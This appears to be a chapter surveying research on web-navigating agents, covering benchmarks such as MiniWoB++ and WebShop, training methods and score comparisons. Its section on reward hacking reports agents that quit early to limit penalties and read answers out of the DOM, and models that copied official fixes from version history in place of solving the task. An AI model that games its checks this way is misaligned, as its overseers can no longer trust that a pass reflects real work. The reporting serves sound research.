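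The first agents did badly. Shi and colleagues reported that theirs could complete a range of the tasks, but *From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance as poor compared with humans. Shi's team had collected 17 hours of human demonstrations, but agents that only imitated these solved just 5% more tasks than one acting at random, according to *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022). On the Alaska Airlines form, the best average reward was 0.57 out of 1.

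### What MiniWoB++ added

Many MiniWoB tasks took only a few clicks on a page whose layout hardly varied. Liu and colleagues added harder ones and called the extended collection MiniWoB++. The new tasks tested three weaknesses:

- **Length:** The original checkbox task asks for up to six ticks. The new one asks for between five and 12, followed by Submit, so it can take 13 steps.
- **Layout:** One task shuffles the order of the boxes on a form, and another changes the form's whole design.
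- **Wording:** A checkbox may show a synonym of the word in the instruction. People also paraphrased the email instructions, so that "Forward Bob's message to Alice" might become "Email Alice the email I got from Bob".

Small changes like these could make an agent fail at a task it seemed to have mastered. Liu and colleagues trained an agent by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and it succeeded 98% of the time on the original checkbox task but 0% on the longer version. It tended to press Submit too early, probably because every demonstration included that click, while the boxes to tick varied.

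### Shopping for a described product

MiniWoB++ still consisted mostly of single pages with instructions generated from templates. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop* to provide longer searches and more natural language. It is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and 12,087 shopping requests written by paid crowdworkers.

The shop has four kinds of page: a search page, a list of results, a product page and a page of further details. The agent can type a search or choose a button, such as a size, a product title or "Back to search". Choosing "Buy" ends the episode. The reward is

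r = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is low enough) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

Suppose a customer wants waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles for under $90. This request has two attributes, one option and a price limit. If the agent buys sneakers that meet every condition except the soft soles, it earns (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. The type match lowers the reward if the agent buys a different kind of product that shares the attributes.

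WebShop therefore measures whether an agent can turn a request into a search, compare products and select the right options. It reports both the average reward, multiplied by 100, and the success rate, which counts only perfect purchases. A fixed rule that searched for the whole request and bought the first result had a reward score of 45.6 but succeeded only 9.6% of the time. The best learned agents succeeded about 29% of the time and expert human shoppers 59.6%.

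Part of the remaining gap comes from the shop itself. Yao and colleagues wrote a program with access to the hidden scoring data that could try every product and option in the search results. Even with the experts' final search terms, it succeeded on only 87.8% of requests, so for about one request in eight, those searches returned nothing that would earn full marks.

### What the environments leave out

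These tasks leave out much of what makes a bot expensive to run. In MiniWoB's login task, the instruction contains the username and password, so the agent needs no credential vault. Sessions don't expire halfway through a form. One MiniWoB++ task interrupts the login with a random pop-up, but unexpected dialogs are rare in the other tasks.

Researchers have also removed delays they found inconvenient. The maintainers offer versions of six tasks without animations or other delays, and list five as excluded because the agent has to wait for something to happen, such as the right moment to press a second button. Both choices make experiments more repeatable, but they also remove the timing problems that scripts face on real systems.

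Most tasks are short. The human demonstrations that Shaw and colleagues used averaged about three steps. WebShop's experts visited 11.3 pages on average and as many as 114, but always within one shop. None of the environments described here includes a task like reading an invoice in one program, entering it in another and checking the saved record.

The biggest difference from office work is that mistakes do no real harm. In one WebShop episode, the customer wanted white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. The agent searched, opened a product and bought it without choosing a size, which earned a reward of 0.2. It would have earned nothing if it had stopped without buying. The reward favours a wrong purchase over no purchase, whereas a company would usually prefer its bot to send a doubtful case to a clerk. MiniWoB also has no way to refer doubtful cases to a person, and an agent that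 gives up does no better than one that guesses wrong.

The pages also contain no attacks on the agent. Sellers wrote WebShop's product descriptions to attract customers, and nobody planted instructions in them to take control of an agent. A program that reads real emails and websites could encounter such instructions.

Humphreys and colleagues point out another simplification, that a MiniWoB++ instruction corresponds exactly to what the scoring program checks. A manager who asks for "the usual supplier" leaves more to interpret. High scores on these pages are evidence that an agent can carry out short, clear instructions, which is useful but only part of a clerk's job.

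### Why scores are hard to compare

Researchers can report a MiniWoB++ score while choosing for themselves what the agent sees, how it acts and which tasks count. For example, how likely an agent is to succeed by chance depends on whether it clicks on page elements or on screen coordinates.

Suppose a page has ten elements and the agent must click three of them in the right order. An agent that chooses elements at random succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Shaw and colleagues' agent instead chooses from a 32-by-32 grid of points. A 40-by-20-pixel button covers about 24 of the 1,024 points, so three correct random clicks occur about once in 78,000 attempts. Clicking elements makes the task easier at the start of training, but the advantage may not last. Humphreys and colleagues also trained their agent on human demonstrations, and it did no better when they let it click elements as well as points.

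An agent that clicks elements may also avoid obstacles that would stop a person. The element click runs through code in the page, according to the Farama Foundation's *Action Space*. Humphreys and colleagues note that such an action can reach an element that isn't visible, so a notice covering the Save button might not block it. Another action types a value straight from the extracted fields, so the agent doesn't have to find and spell the supplier's name.

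The DOM can also reveal answers. In a task that asks the agent to read distorted text and type it, the DOM contains the plain text. It also contains the shapes in many of the drawing tasks. When Humphreys and colleagues took the DOM away from their agent, CC-Net, its performance fell by 75%.

An agent whose only mouse action is clicking elements cannot do other tasks, such as dragging a box or clicking a particular point in a drawing. Liu and colleagues therefore tested only the 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks that suited their agent's actions. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on those 40 scores 95% if researchers ignore the other 40 and 47.5% if they count them as failures.

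Later papers select different tasks. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2018) uses a version of the flight-booking task with only the first form. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) omits every task that requires typing. *SeeClick* (2024) compares its agent with each earlier one on the tasks they have in common, which is fairer, but the set of tasks changes from one comparison to the next.

The rules for success and the limits on actions also vary. EvalScope, a current tool for testing AI models, counts any positive reward as success, so a partly correct answer can pass. Liu and colleagues had switched partial credit off for the MiniWoB tasks. By default, EvalScope also stops after ten turns of one browser action each, which is too few for the longest checkbox task. SeeClick's limit is 30 actions, while *System1-Arena* (2026) sets a separate limit for each task.

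| | Tasks | What the agent sees | How it clicks | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 40 from MiniWoB, plus new ones | DOM | Elements | Full success only |
| Humphreys and colleagues | 104 | Screenshot and DOM | Points | Average reward, ignoring time |
| Shaw and colleagues | 59 | Screenshot | Points | Average reward, ignoring time |
| EvalScope's *MiniWoB* | 125 | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Either | Any positive reward |

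An average reward also doesn't show how errors are spread across forms. On a harder version of the Alaska Airlines form, with seven values to enter, Liu and colleagues' agent averaged 0.86. It could have made one mistake on every form, which would make every search wrong, or filled in most forms perfectly and a few very badly.

Comparisons with humans also depend on the set-up, so an agent can beat a human baseline without being better at ordinary computer work. In Humphreys and colleagues' study, participants rarely managed to click moving items before they disappeared, probably because of network delay, and most had to learn to use a Unix terminal before they could delete a file with it.

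WebShop has the same problem. Shaw and colleagues converted it to screenshots, so the agent had to click on the search box and type instead of using a single "search" action, and had to scroll to reach buttons further down the page. Their agent scored 46.7, close to the 45.6 scored by a rule that buys the first result, but the rule used WebShop's ready-made actions and didn't have to find the search box.

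## How agents learned to fill in web forms from sparse rewards

Shi and colleagues' MiniWoB agents performed far worse than human users. The main obstacle for later researchers was that an untrained agent almost never earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. OpenAI returned to the project years later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, Casey Chu, one of the developers of ChatGPT agent, traces its computer-use part to the 2017 work and says its codename was "World of Bits 2".

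### Why random clicking fails

Suppose that a web form has 50 elements and the agent must click five of them in the right order. An agent that chooses at random has a 1 in 50 chance of being right at each step, so the probability that an episode succeeds is

(1/50)⁵ = 1/312,500,000

At ten seconds per episode, a single browser exploring at random would take an average of about 99 years to succeed once. Each extra click would make success 50 times less likely. In *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that the chance of completing a chain of steps by random exploration falls exponentially with the length of the chain.

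If a rule narrows the choice at each step to four candidates that always include the right element, the probability rises to (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The same browser would then succeed about once every three hours.

If the rule excludes the right element at any step, the agent cannot succeed however long it tries. A rule that keeps the right element 90% of the time at each of the five steps leaves only 59% of episodes solvable.

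### Workflow-guided exploration

People's demonstrations can supply such a rule. The usual way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, but a large network that copies ten of them tends to memorise their details. Liu and colleagues used them only to limit what the agent tries. Their method, workflow-guided exploration, works as follows for an email task:

1. A person demonstrates the task, for example by forwarding a message from Bob.
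2. For each action in the demonstration, a program lists every description that fits it. If the person clicked on Bob's message, the list includes "click an element near the text 'Bob'" and "click any element of this type". The first is useless when the next message comes from Alice, and the second allows too many irrelevant clicks.
3. A workflow consists of one description for each step. The program stores all the possible workflows as a lattice, a diagram in which every path from the first step to the last is one workflow.
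4. In a new episode, the program picks a demonstration with the same kind of goal. At each step it draws a description from the lattice, favouring those with high scores, and then chooses at random among the actions that fit.
5. Reinforcement learning raises the scores of descriptions that led to reward.
6. The program saves successful episodes in a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and trains a neural network on them. The network also makes its own attempts and adds its successes to the buffer.

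The lattice makes learning easier because the agent adjusts a score for each description of an action, not for each whole workflow. If each of four actions has 20 possible descriptions, there are 160,000 workflows but only 80 scores to adjust.

For a task that asks the agent to search for "Cheree" and click on the fifth result, the program learned this workflow (put into words here):

```
TYPE any value from the instruction into an element near a button
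CLICK the element with the text "Search"
CLICK the element with the text ">"
CLICK the element whose text is the name in the instruction
```

This workflow is too crude to solve the task reliably. It may type the number 5 instead of the name, and it clicks ">" once no matter which result the instruction asks for. But it succeeds often enough to fill the buffer with correct episodes for many names. The network takes the page as input, so it can learn from these episodes when to go to the next page. The network never trains directly on the human demonstrations, which reduces the risk of memorising them.

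Liu and colleagues designed their network, DOMNet, to handle a common difficulty with web pages. A checkbox and its label are usually separate elements, so a network that considers each element alone cannot tell which box to tick. DOMNet represents each element with four sets of numbers, which encode its type and text, the elements within 30 pixels of it, its close relatives in the DOM tree, and the words it shares with the instruction. The network then chooses an action using attention, a calculation that gives more weight to the most relevant elements and parts of the instruction.

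The table shows success rates in per cent. The first column of results is for DOMNet trained by cloning ten demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning.

| Task | Cloning, then reinforcement | Workflows alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 5 to 12 boxes | 0 | 43 | 84 |
| Tick boxes that show synonyms | 51 | 34 | 94 |
| Tick up to 6 boxes after training on up to 3 | 64 | 17 | 64 |
| Fill in a form whose boxes change order | 5 | 78 | 100 |
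| Fill in a form whose design changes | 99 | 9 | 100 |
| Follow a paraphrased email instruction | 28 | 0 | 93 |
| Act on every matching social media post | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network outperforms the workflows most clearly on the form whose design changes, because a workflow cannot respond to what is on the page. The full method failed on the last task, which can take 12 actions, presumably because exploration produced too few successes.

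Both agents scored 64% in the third row. If the test asked for each number of ticks from zero to six equally often, four of the seven numbers, or 57%, would have occurred in training. Both agents would then have learned little about ticking more boxes than they had practised. Workflows help an agent find rewards in its training tasks, but they give it no experience of longer ones.

On several of the hardest tasks, the method earned more reward with ten demonstrations than behavioral cloning followed by reinforcement learning did with 1,000. On the original Alaska Airlines form, it averaged a reward of 0.97 out of 1 after a single demonstration, while Shi and colleagues' agent had averaged 0.57 with about 80.

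People still had to demonstrate every new task. The researchers also designed the language for describing actions, which could not express "click a synonym of this word", so workflows alone did poorly on the task that required it. The workflows also needed instructions divided into labelled fields, such as "from: Bob". Even when the email instructions were paraphrased, the program had these fields during training, although the network did not.

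### Learning without demonstrations

In *DOM-Q-NET*, Jia, Kiros and Ba (2019) removed the demonstrations and tried to learn more from each rare success. Their agent uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s (the current page and instruction) and then acts as well as possible. Later rewards count slightly less toward this total.

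Typing creates too many actions to estimate separately. On the larger pages, the agent could choose from 60 elements and 18 words in the instruction, which makes 1,080 pairs. DOM-Q-NET divides an action into three choices:

- the element to click or type into
- the token, a word from the instruction that the agent can type
- the mode, either click or type.

The network rates each choice separately and adds the ratings:

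Q(s, a) = Q(s, element) + Q(s, token) + Q(s, mode)

It now needs only 60 + 18 + 2 = 80 ratings, and the agent picks the highest-rated option in each group. If the mode is "click", the browser ignores the word.

After each action, the training program calculates a target from the reward r and the next page s′:

y = r + γ × [max Q(s′, element) + max Q(s′, token) + max Q(s′, mode)]

Here γ is 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, (y − Q(s, a))². Suppose the agent types a password, and its three ratings for this action add up to 0.60. The action earns no immediate reward, but the best ratings on the next page add up to 0.90. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, so the program raises the ratings for typing the password. When the final click earns a reward of 1, the episode ends and the target is 1. Over many updates,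 the ratings also rise for the earlier actions that made that click possible.

The program takes the next page's ratings from an older copy of the network, which it replaces every 200 updates. Otherwise, the training target would shift with every update.

The drawback of the split is that the network rates the words independently of which box the agent will choose. On an empty login form, the two boxes might have equal ratings, and so might the username and the password. Typing the password into the username box would then have the same total rating as typing the username there. The agent can avoid this mistake by always filling in the boxes in the same order, and it did learn to log in reliably.

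Before rating the elements, DOM-Q-NET passes information between neighbours in the DOM tree, usually three times. When Jia and colleagues removed this step, the agent failed the checkbox task because the network could not distinguish many of the boxes. DOMNet also combined information from neighbours, but its designers specified in more detail which neighbours to use.

DOM-Q-NET reached a 100% success rate on most tasks, including a calendar task that earlier agents had failed even with demonstrations. Training one network on nine tasks together took about 63,000 steps, compared with 127,000 for nine separate networks, so some of what it learned on one task helped with others.

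The agent did not master the email inbox task, scoring 54% according to Humphreys and colleagues. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the task's lack of easy cases. The checkbox task sometimes requires no ticks, so the agent can earn the reward with a single click on Submit and build on that success. Random exploration therefore worked partly because MiniWoB happened to include easy episodes, which an accounting form with eight required boxes would not offer.

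The researchers still adapted their setup to the task, giving the agent more rounds of information passing on the large social media page and longer training on harder tasks. The agent could also type only one word from the instruction at a time, so it could not enter a supplier name like "Northfield Supplies" in one step.

### Making a difficult form easier

If a form has no easy cases, researchers can create them. *Learning to Navigate the Web* does this for a flight form that needs two airports and a date. With more than 700 airports, there are over 14 million possible instructions, and the agent chooses from up to 300 combinations of element and value at each step.

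Its network, QWeb, rates the elements first and then rates the values for each element, which avoids the problem of separate ratings on the login form. A second part of the network compares the words in the instruction directly with the words on each element, so that it doesn't have to learn every airport code from scratch. Neither part was enough, and the agent never completed the form until the researchers also changed its training. They tried three changes:

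- **Warm starts:** Before the agent's turn, a program called an oracle, which already knows the right actions, completes parts of the form. It acts on each element with a probability that starts at about 0.85 and gradually falls to zero. At 0.85, all three values would already be correct in 61% of episodes.
- **Smaller goals:** At first the agent has to complete only one element, then two, and eventually the whole form.
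- **Partial rewards:** Each correct value immediately earns about a third of a point. The agent loses the credit if it changes the value to a wrong one, so it cannot collect points by entering the same date repeatedly.

With the word comparison, either of the first two changes raised the success rate above 90%, and partial rewards raised it to 100%. QWeb also solved the task of acting on every matching social media post, on which workflow-guided exploration had scored 0%.

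Learning from demonstrations was still faster where it worked. Liu and colleagues' agent learned several easy tasks in fewer than 1,000 steps on average, while QWeb took more than 3,000, and as many as 96,000 for the login form.

Relying on an oracle is a serious limitation, because a company with a program that can already fill in the form correctly has little need to train an agent for it. A second method avoids this by working backwards from a completed form. A simple program fills in the form with random airports and a date. Another network, INET, then generates the instruction that this form would satisfy, such as "from: WTK, to: LON, date: 10/21/2016". The agent practises following that instruction, and the training program can give partial rewards by comparing the agent's work with the completed form.

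INET made no errors in 96% of the instructions it generated, and most of its errors involved the date. The agent trained on these instructions still succeeded 99% of the time.

This method needs other preparation in place of the oracle. Somebody has to write the random form-filling program, including rules for controls such as radio buttons, and give it a list of airports. INET also has to train on completed forms paired with matching instructions. A MiniWoB page can generate any number of these pairs, but an airline's live website does not provide them.

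### Training on generated websites

The agents described so far trained on the same kinds of page they were tested on. A redesign could therefore require more training, much as it requires an RPA developer to repair selectors. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) tried to prepare agents for unfamiliar sites by having a second network design new sites throughout training.

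The designer network builds sites from 40 ready-made parts, 26 of which require the agent to enter something. For example, when the designer adds a box for a first name, the program adds a first name to the instruction. The other 14 are links between pages or distractions such as carousels of products.

Two agents attempt each site, and the designer's reward is their "regret":

regret = max(R₁, R₂) − ½(R₁ + R₂)

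R₁ and R₂ are the agents' rewards. If one agent earns 1 and the other −1, the regret is 1. If both succeed or both fail equally badly, it is 0. The designer therefore gains nothing from sites that are too easy or too hard for both agents, and gains most from sites that only one can complete.

Early in training, however, both agents fail almost everywhere, so the regret gives the designer little guidance. The researchers therefore added a second term that penalises the designer for adding parts when the better agent does badly and rewards it for adding them when that agent does well. With this term, agents completed more than 80% of the easiest test sites, none of which they had seen in training.

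In their 2022 follow-up, Gur and colleagues identified another weakness of regret. If every site is solvable and the designer's reward compares the learner with a perfect agent, the designer can maximise its reward by adding boxes until the learner never succeeds. A revised difficulty term removes this incentive, because the designer loses reward for each added part if all the agents do badly.

The second column below is for PAIRED, the earlier method that the researchers based their use of regret on. The last column gives the range across four difficulty levels.

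| Test site | PAIRED, familiar parts | 2022 method, familiar parts | 2022 method, parts from real websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 20% | 92% | 44–63% |
| Address | 8% | 98% | 25–38% |
| Payment | 16% | 93% | 9–23% |
| Flight | 20% | 95% | 23–31% |
| Shopping | 6% | 95% | 31–44% |

The high scores are for new arrangements of the 40 parts the agents had trained on. For the last column, the researchers trained agents on 3,500 parts taken from 200 real websites and tested them on sites outside that set. These agents failed on most unfamiliar payment forms, so they were not ready to work unattended, though the researchers call the result strong in the paper's summary. They suggest that the failures were partly due to the mix of parts, since most of the real ones were username, password and address boxes.

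An agent trained on the real parts also completed 90% of address forms built from the original 40 parts, but it scored 0% on a simple MiniWoB text-entry task. Training on generated sites can make an agent less dependent on one layout, but people still have to collect suitable parts and match each one to a field in the instruction.

### Constraints written by a language model

By 2025, researchers could ask a general-purpose model to supply some of the knowledge that Liu and colleagues had built into their constraint language. *Cracking the Code of Action* uses GPT-4o, a model that accepts both text and images, to write a script that limits where the agent may click:

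1. The model receives a screenshot, a description of the task and some sample instructions. It lists useful kinds of action, such as "click a tab".
2. It marks the objects involved, and a program cuts small pictures of them out of the screenshot.
3. It writes a script that searches any new screenshot for those pictures and returns the permitted actions and positions.
4. A second model reviews the script, up to three times. The researchers keep the version that best matches five screenshots on which they have marked the right answers.
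5. The agent then learns by Q-learning, choosing only from the actions that the script permits.

Without the script, the agent can take four kinds of mouse action at each of 1,024 points on the screen, for a total of 4,096 possible actions. On a page with two buttons, the script should leave only clicks on those buttons. The language model runs before training, so the agent doesn't have to call it at every step.

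The researchers tested the method on 23 tasks. They estimate that early in training, after 1,000 steps, the agent had learned more than ten times as efficiently as it did without the constraints. On average, it also did better than agents trained to imitate up to 200 demonstrations, but worse than agents trained on 1,000. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers mostly chose tasks for which the model had written accurate scripts.

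The constraints helped much less with long tasks. When the task was to tick five to 12 boxes, the agent succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 84% for workflow-guided exploration. One reason is that the scripts do not use the instruction, so they can find all the checkboxes but not the ones the user wants. The researchers intended this, so that the scripts would narrow the choices without solving the task. Suppose a page has 12 boxes and a Submit button, and the instruction names five boxes. An agent choosing at random from these 13 elements would tick the five, in any order, and then press Submit only about once in 40,000 attempts.

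Liu and colleagues' workflows can refer to the instruction, for example by clicking the element whose text matches a given field. They also keep the number and order of steps from a demonstration. DOMNet reads the DOM while the newer agent works from screenshots, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints. The researchers also blame the underlying learning agent for the poor results on tasks with several steps.

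With the generated scripts, people don't have to demonstrate each task or design a constraint language, but someone still has to mark the five test screenshots. The scripts may also miss a button whose appearance has changed, as image-based RPA scripts can, and the agent then can't click the button even if it has learned that it should. The researchers left out tasks that require typing and most tasks with varying text, so their results don't show whether the agent could enter an invoice.

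### When the reward favours the wrong behaviour

Finding rewards more easily helps only if the reward measures what its designers want. In some of QWeb's failed training runs on the flight form, the agent learned to press Submit immediately. The reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure, minus 0.1 for every action. A simple calculation shows why giving up made sense:

- Pressing Submit at once scores −1 − 0.1 = −1.1.
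- Taking ten actions and failing scores −1 − 1 = −2.
- Taking ten actions and succeeding scores 1 − 1 = 0.

An attempt that takes ten actions is worthwhile only if the agent has at least a 45% chance of success. An untrained agent has almost no chance, so it learned to press Submit at once and fail with as small a penalty as possible. Removing the penalty for each action, or the penalty for failure, did not help. The agent either still pressed Submit at once or clicked at random until it ran out of steps.

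Liu and colleagues saw related failures in the agent trained by cloning and then reinforcement learning. It submitted the form too early and sometimes ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly. They attributed this to the agent memorising parts of the demonstrations rather than to the reward, so changing the reward alone might not have helped.

A loose success test can also hide failures from researchers. The Alaska Airlines form task gives partial credit, so counting every positive reward as a success would have inflated the success rate. Liu and colleagues therefore reported the average reward instead.

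*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases, known as reward hacking, into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule favours the wrong behaviour, as it did when QWeb gave up, and the remedy is to change the rule. In the second, the rule may be reasonable, but the environment lets the agent bypass the task, as MiniWoB's distorted-text task did by including the plain text in the DOM.

More capable agents find more elaborate ways around a task. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models training on programming tasks copied existing solutions instead of writing their own. One used a project's version history to find the official fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. Others found spare copies of the missing code in neighbouring folders. The researchers deleted these copies and stopped the models from altering the test files. Similarly, developers of an invoice agent could keep the correct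 answers off the machine it uses and check the saved record through an account it cannot access.

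## Imitating human demonstrations and moving to real websites

Behavioural cloning avoids having to design a reward, because the agent learns from recordings of people doing the task. In the first MiniWoB experiments, agents trained only on demonstrations did barely better than random ones. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that the main reason for these poor results was a lack of data.

### How small mistakes grow

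Cloning adjusts the policy so that it gives a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. For N recorded actions, training minimises

L = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the instruction and what the demonstrator saw at one moment, aᵢ is the action the demonstrator then took, and π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so training mostly raises the probability of demonstrated actions that were unlikely under the policy.

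The formula covers only the screens that demonstrators reached. Suppose a cloned agent filling in the eight-step invoice form chooses correctly 98% of the time on familiar screens. At the fourth step, it clicks slightly too high and opens the calendar, which covers the amount box. No demonstrator had the calendar open at that point, so no recording shows how to close it. The agent types the amount anyway, and this second mistake changes the date and leads to an even less familiar screen, a process called compounding error.

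If an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, it completes an eight-step form 85% of the time (0.98⁸) and takes an average of 0.69 wrong actions per attempt. On a form twice as long, the average is 2.5, nearly four times as many. An agent that always recovered immediately would average 0.16 wrong actions on the shorter form and 0.32 on the longer one. Demonstrators can help by recording how they recover from mistakes. Reinforcement learning also helps, because the agent practises on the screens that its own mistakes produce.

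### CC-Net and 6,300 hours of demonstrations

Humphreys and colleagues paid 77 people by the hour to do the 104 MiniWoB++ tasks. They collected more than 2.4 million demonstrations totaling about 6,300 hours, roughly 370 times the 17 hours available in 2017. They cut out pauses and discarded the roughly 5% of demonstrations that had failed.

The agent, CC-Net, used the same controls as the demonstrators. At each step it chose from ten actions: doing nothing, seven mouse actions (such as clicking, pressing or scrolling), pressing a key, and typing a value that the page had already extracted from the instruction. It could move the pointer to any position on a 51-by-51 grid.

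The network works in four stages:

1. Image-processing layers convert a screenshot of 165 by 220 pixels into 154 sets of numbers.
2. A small language component converts the instruction and the text of the DOM elements into numbers. It has entries for 370 words, and all other words share 1,000 further entries.
3. A transformer, a network that relates each part of its input to the others, combines the picture and the text.
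4. Two memory layers add information from earlier steps, and the network chooses the action, the pointer position, the key and the text.

Each training update gave equal weight to behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning. One network learned all 104 tasks together, and it needed less training on each task than a network trained on that task alone.

CC-Net matched the average human score on MiniWoB++. The table gives average rewards on some of the tasks, including those earned by a version trained by cloning alone.

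| Task | People | CC-Net | Cloning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a named button | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Log in | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Tick 5 to 12 boxes | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Tick boxes that show synonyms | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Copy and paste text | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Repeat a sequence of buttons | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The average conceals some large differences. CC-Net failed the last task because it looked at the screen only about twice a second and often missed a button in the sequence.

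Cloning alone averaged 35.6% on the 45 tasks that *SeeClick* uses for comparison. Humphreys and colleagues do not explain why it scored zero on tasks as simple as logging in. The cloned policy must have been wrong often, or have made the same mistake every time, because occasional slips would not lower the score that far. If a login takes ten actions, an agent that gets each action right 98% of the time would succeed in 82% of attempts. Its accuracy would have to fall to about 63% per action before it succeeded only once in a hundred attempts.

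Reinforcement learning alone also did much worse than the combination. The amount of data mattered just as much. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, the network memorised them and did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Its performance kept improving as demonstrations were added, up to the full dataset. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, so small differences mean little, but these differences were large.

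The researchers also removed parts of the agent's input. Removing the screenshot hurt performance much less than removing the DOM, so CC-Net would have struggled with a remote desktop that sends only a picture. When they took away the ready-made text values, the agent could still fill in forms because it had learned from the demonstrators to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the box.

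Repeating the method for every office task would take a lot of human labor. The demonstrators spent an average of 60 hours on each MiniWoB++ task, though a person can complete most of these tasks in a few seconds.

### From a simulated shop to Amazon and eBay

An agent that does well on a simulated page may have learned only what works on that page. Yao and colleagues tested this by running agents trained in WebShop, their simulated shop, on Amazon and eBay without further training.

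The agents had learned from about 1,000 human shopping sessions. One network wrote the search query and another chose which button to press. The researchers then trained the second network further with reinforcement learning. For the live test, they gave the agents 100 shopping requests and scored the results by hand. The table shows how often each agent chose a product that met every condition in the request.

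| | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: take the first result | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Cloning | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People | 59.6% | 65% | 40% |

The agents kept most of their ability on search engines they had never used. Amazon's better search engine also helped the simple rule. With only 100 requests, the difference between 25% and 19% on Amazon could be due to chance. The eBay result is more convincing.

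A small program converted each live page into the simplified format the agents had trained on, which made the test easier than ordinary browsing because they did not have to cope with either site's layout. The results show that the agents' ability to choose products transferred to live sites, but not that they could have found the Buy button themselves.

Reinforcement learning raised the average reward in WebShop from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but slightly lowered the share of perfect purchases. The agent visited about half as many pages and was worse at selecting options such as size and colour. Its average reward could still rise because WebShop gives partial credit for imperfect purchases.

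### Models that already knew the words

Yao and colleagues' agents chose buttons using BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text. When the researchers replaced it with an untrained network of the same design, the agents' success rate fell by nearly two-thirds.

Pretraining helps because forms use ordinary words. A model trained on millions of pages where "departure date", "leaving on" and "outbound" appear in similar contexts can match an instruction that uses one phrase to a field labeled with another. CC-Net started with arbitrary numbers for each word and had to learn such connections from demonstrations and rewards.

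From 2022, researchers increasingly built web agents on pretrained models. Some fine-tuned a model, continuing its training on demonstrations, usually with the same cloning objective as before. Others left the model unchanged and put instructions and a few worked examples in its prompt. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of agent. Fine-tuned agents had needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, while prompted ones needed only hundreds.

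RCI, a prompted agent, writes a plan, looks for errors in it, revises it, and then checks each action against the page. Synapse, another prompted agent, relies on more preparation by its designers. It turns the instruction for a date task into explicit steps, such as clicking "Prev" seven times, and its designers had to adapt such translations to individual MiniWoB tasks.

These agents read the page's code. Agents working from screenshots also had to find the place on the screen that a description refers to, which researchers call grounding. General models were bad at this at first. GPT-4V, OpenAI's early image-reading model, clicked the right place only 16.2% of the time in *SeeClick*'s test of screenshots from phones, computers and websites.

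*SeeClick* trained a smaller model on a million examples, many of them generated automatically from web pages whose code gives the text and position of each element. The model then needed only 2,800 MiniWoB episodes to reach 67.0% on 35 tasks, while the agent that Shaw and colleagues had trained on 1.3 million episodes scored 64.6%. Without those million examples, the same model scored 48.4%, so general pretraining alone does not explain why it needed so few episodes.

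### When two easy tasks become one hard task

By 2023, the best of these agents scored above the human average on MiniWoB. To test whether the agents could do several of its tasks in a row, Furuta and colleagues built CompWoB, a set of 50 longer tasks that each combine two to eight of the originals. In one, the agent must tick some boxes, enter a password and then close a dialog. The agents had examples of the separate tasks but none of the combinations.

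| | Single tasks | Combined tasks | Combined, instructions out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agents, using GPT-3.5 | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned agents | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

In the last column, the instruction mentions a later step first, as in "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button".

The prompted agents' scores fell further than ordinary errors would explain. An agent that completes 94% of single tasks should complete two independent ones 88% of the time, and even eight 61% of the time. The agents often left out steps in the middle. Furuta and colleagues suggest that the prompts suited the original tasks too closely, which fits the results for Synapse. It scored highest on single tasks, at 98.5%, but only 41.4% on combined tasks, even with the stronger GPT-4. RCI did best of the prompted agents on the combined tasks, with 56.0%.

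The fine-tuned agents' performance dropped less, and one trained on a more even mixture of easy and difficult tasks reached 61.5%. The models date from 2023, and current agents complete much longer tasks, but the experiment is still a good reason not to infer performance on a whole process from performance on its parts.

### Why MiniWoB++ stopped separating the leaders

Furuta and colleagues' comparison on 56 single tasks also shows how little room the benchmark had left:

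| | Average success |
|---|---|
| People | 93.5% |
| CC-Net | 93.5% |
| RCI with GPT-4 | 94.0% |
| Furuta and colleagues' fine-tuned agent | 95.2% |
| Synapse | 98.5% |

Later scores are not always higher. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, report about 70% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a different selection of 30 tasks and gave the model the page's raw HTML, so the lower figure does not mean Claude was worse than the agents of 2023.

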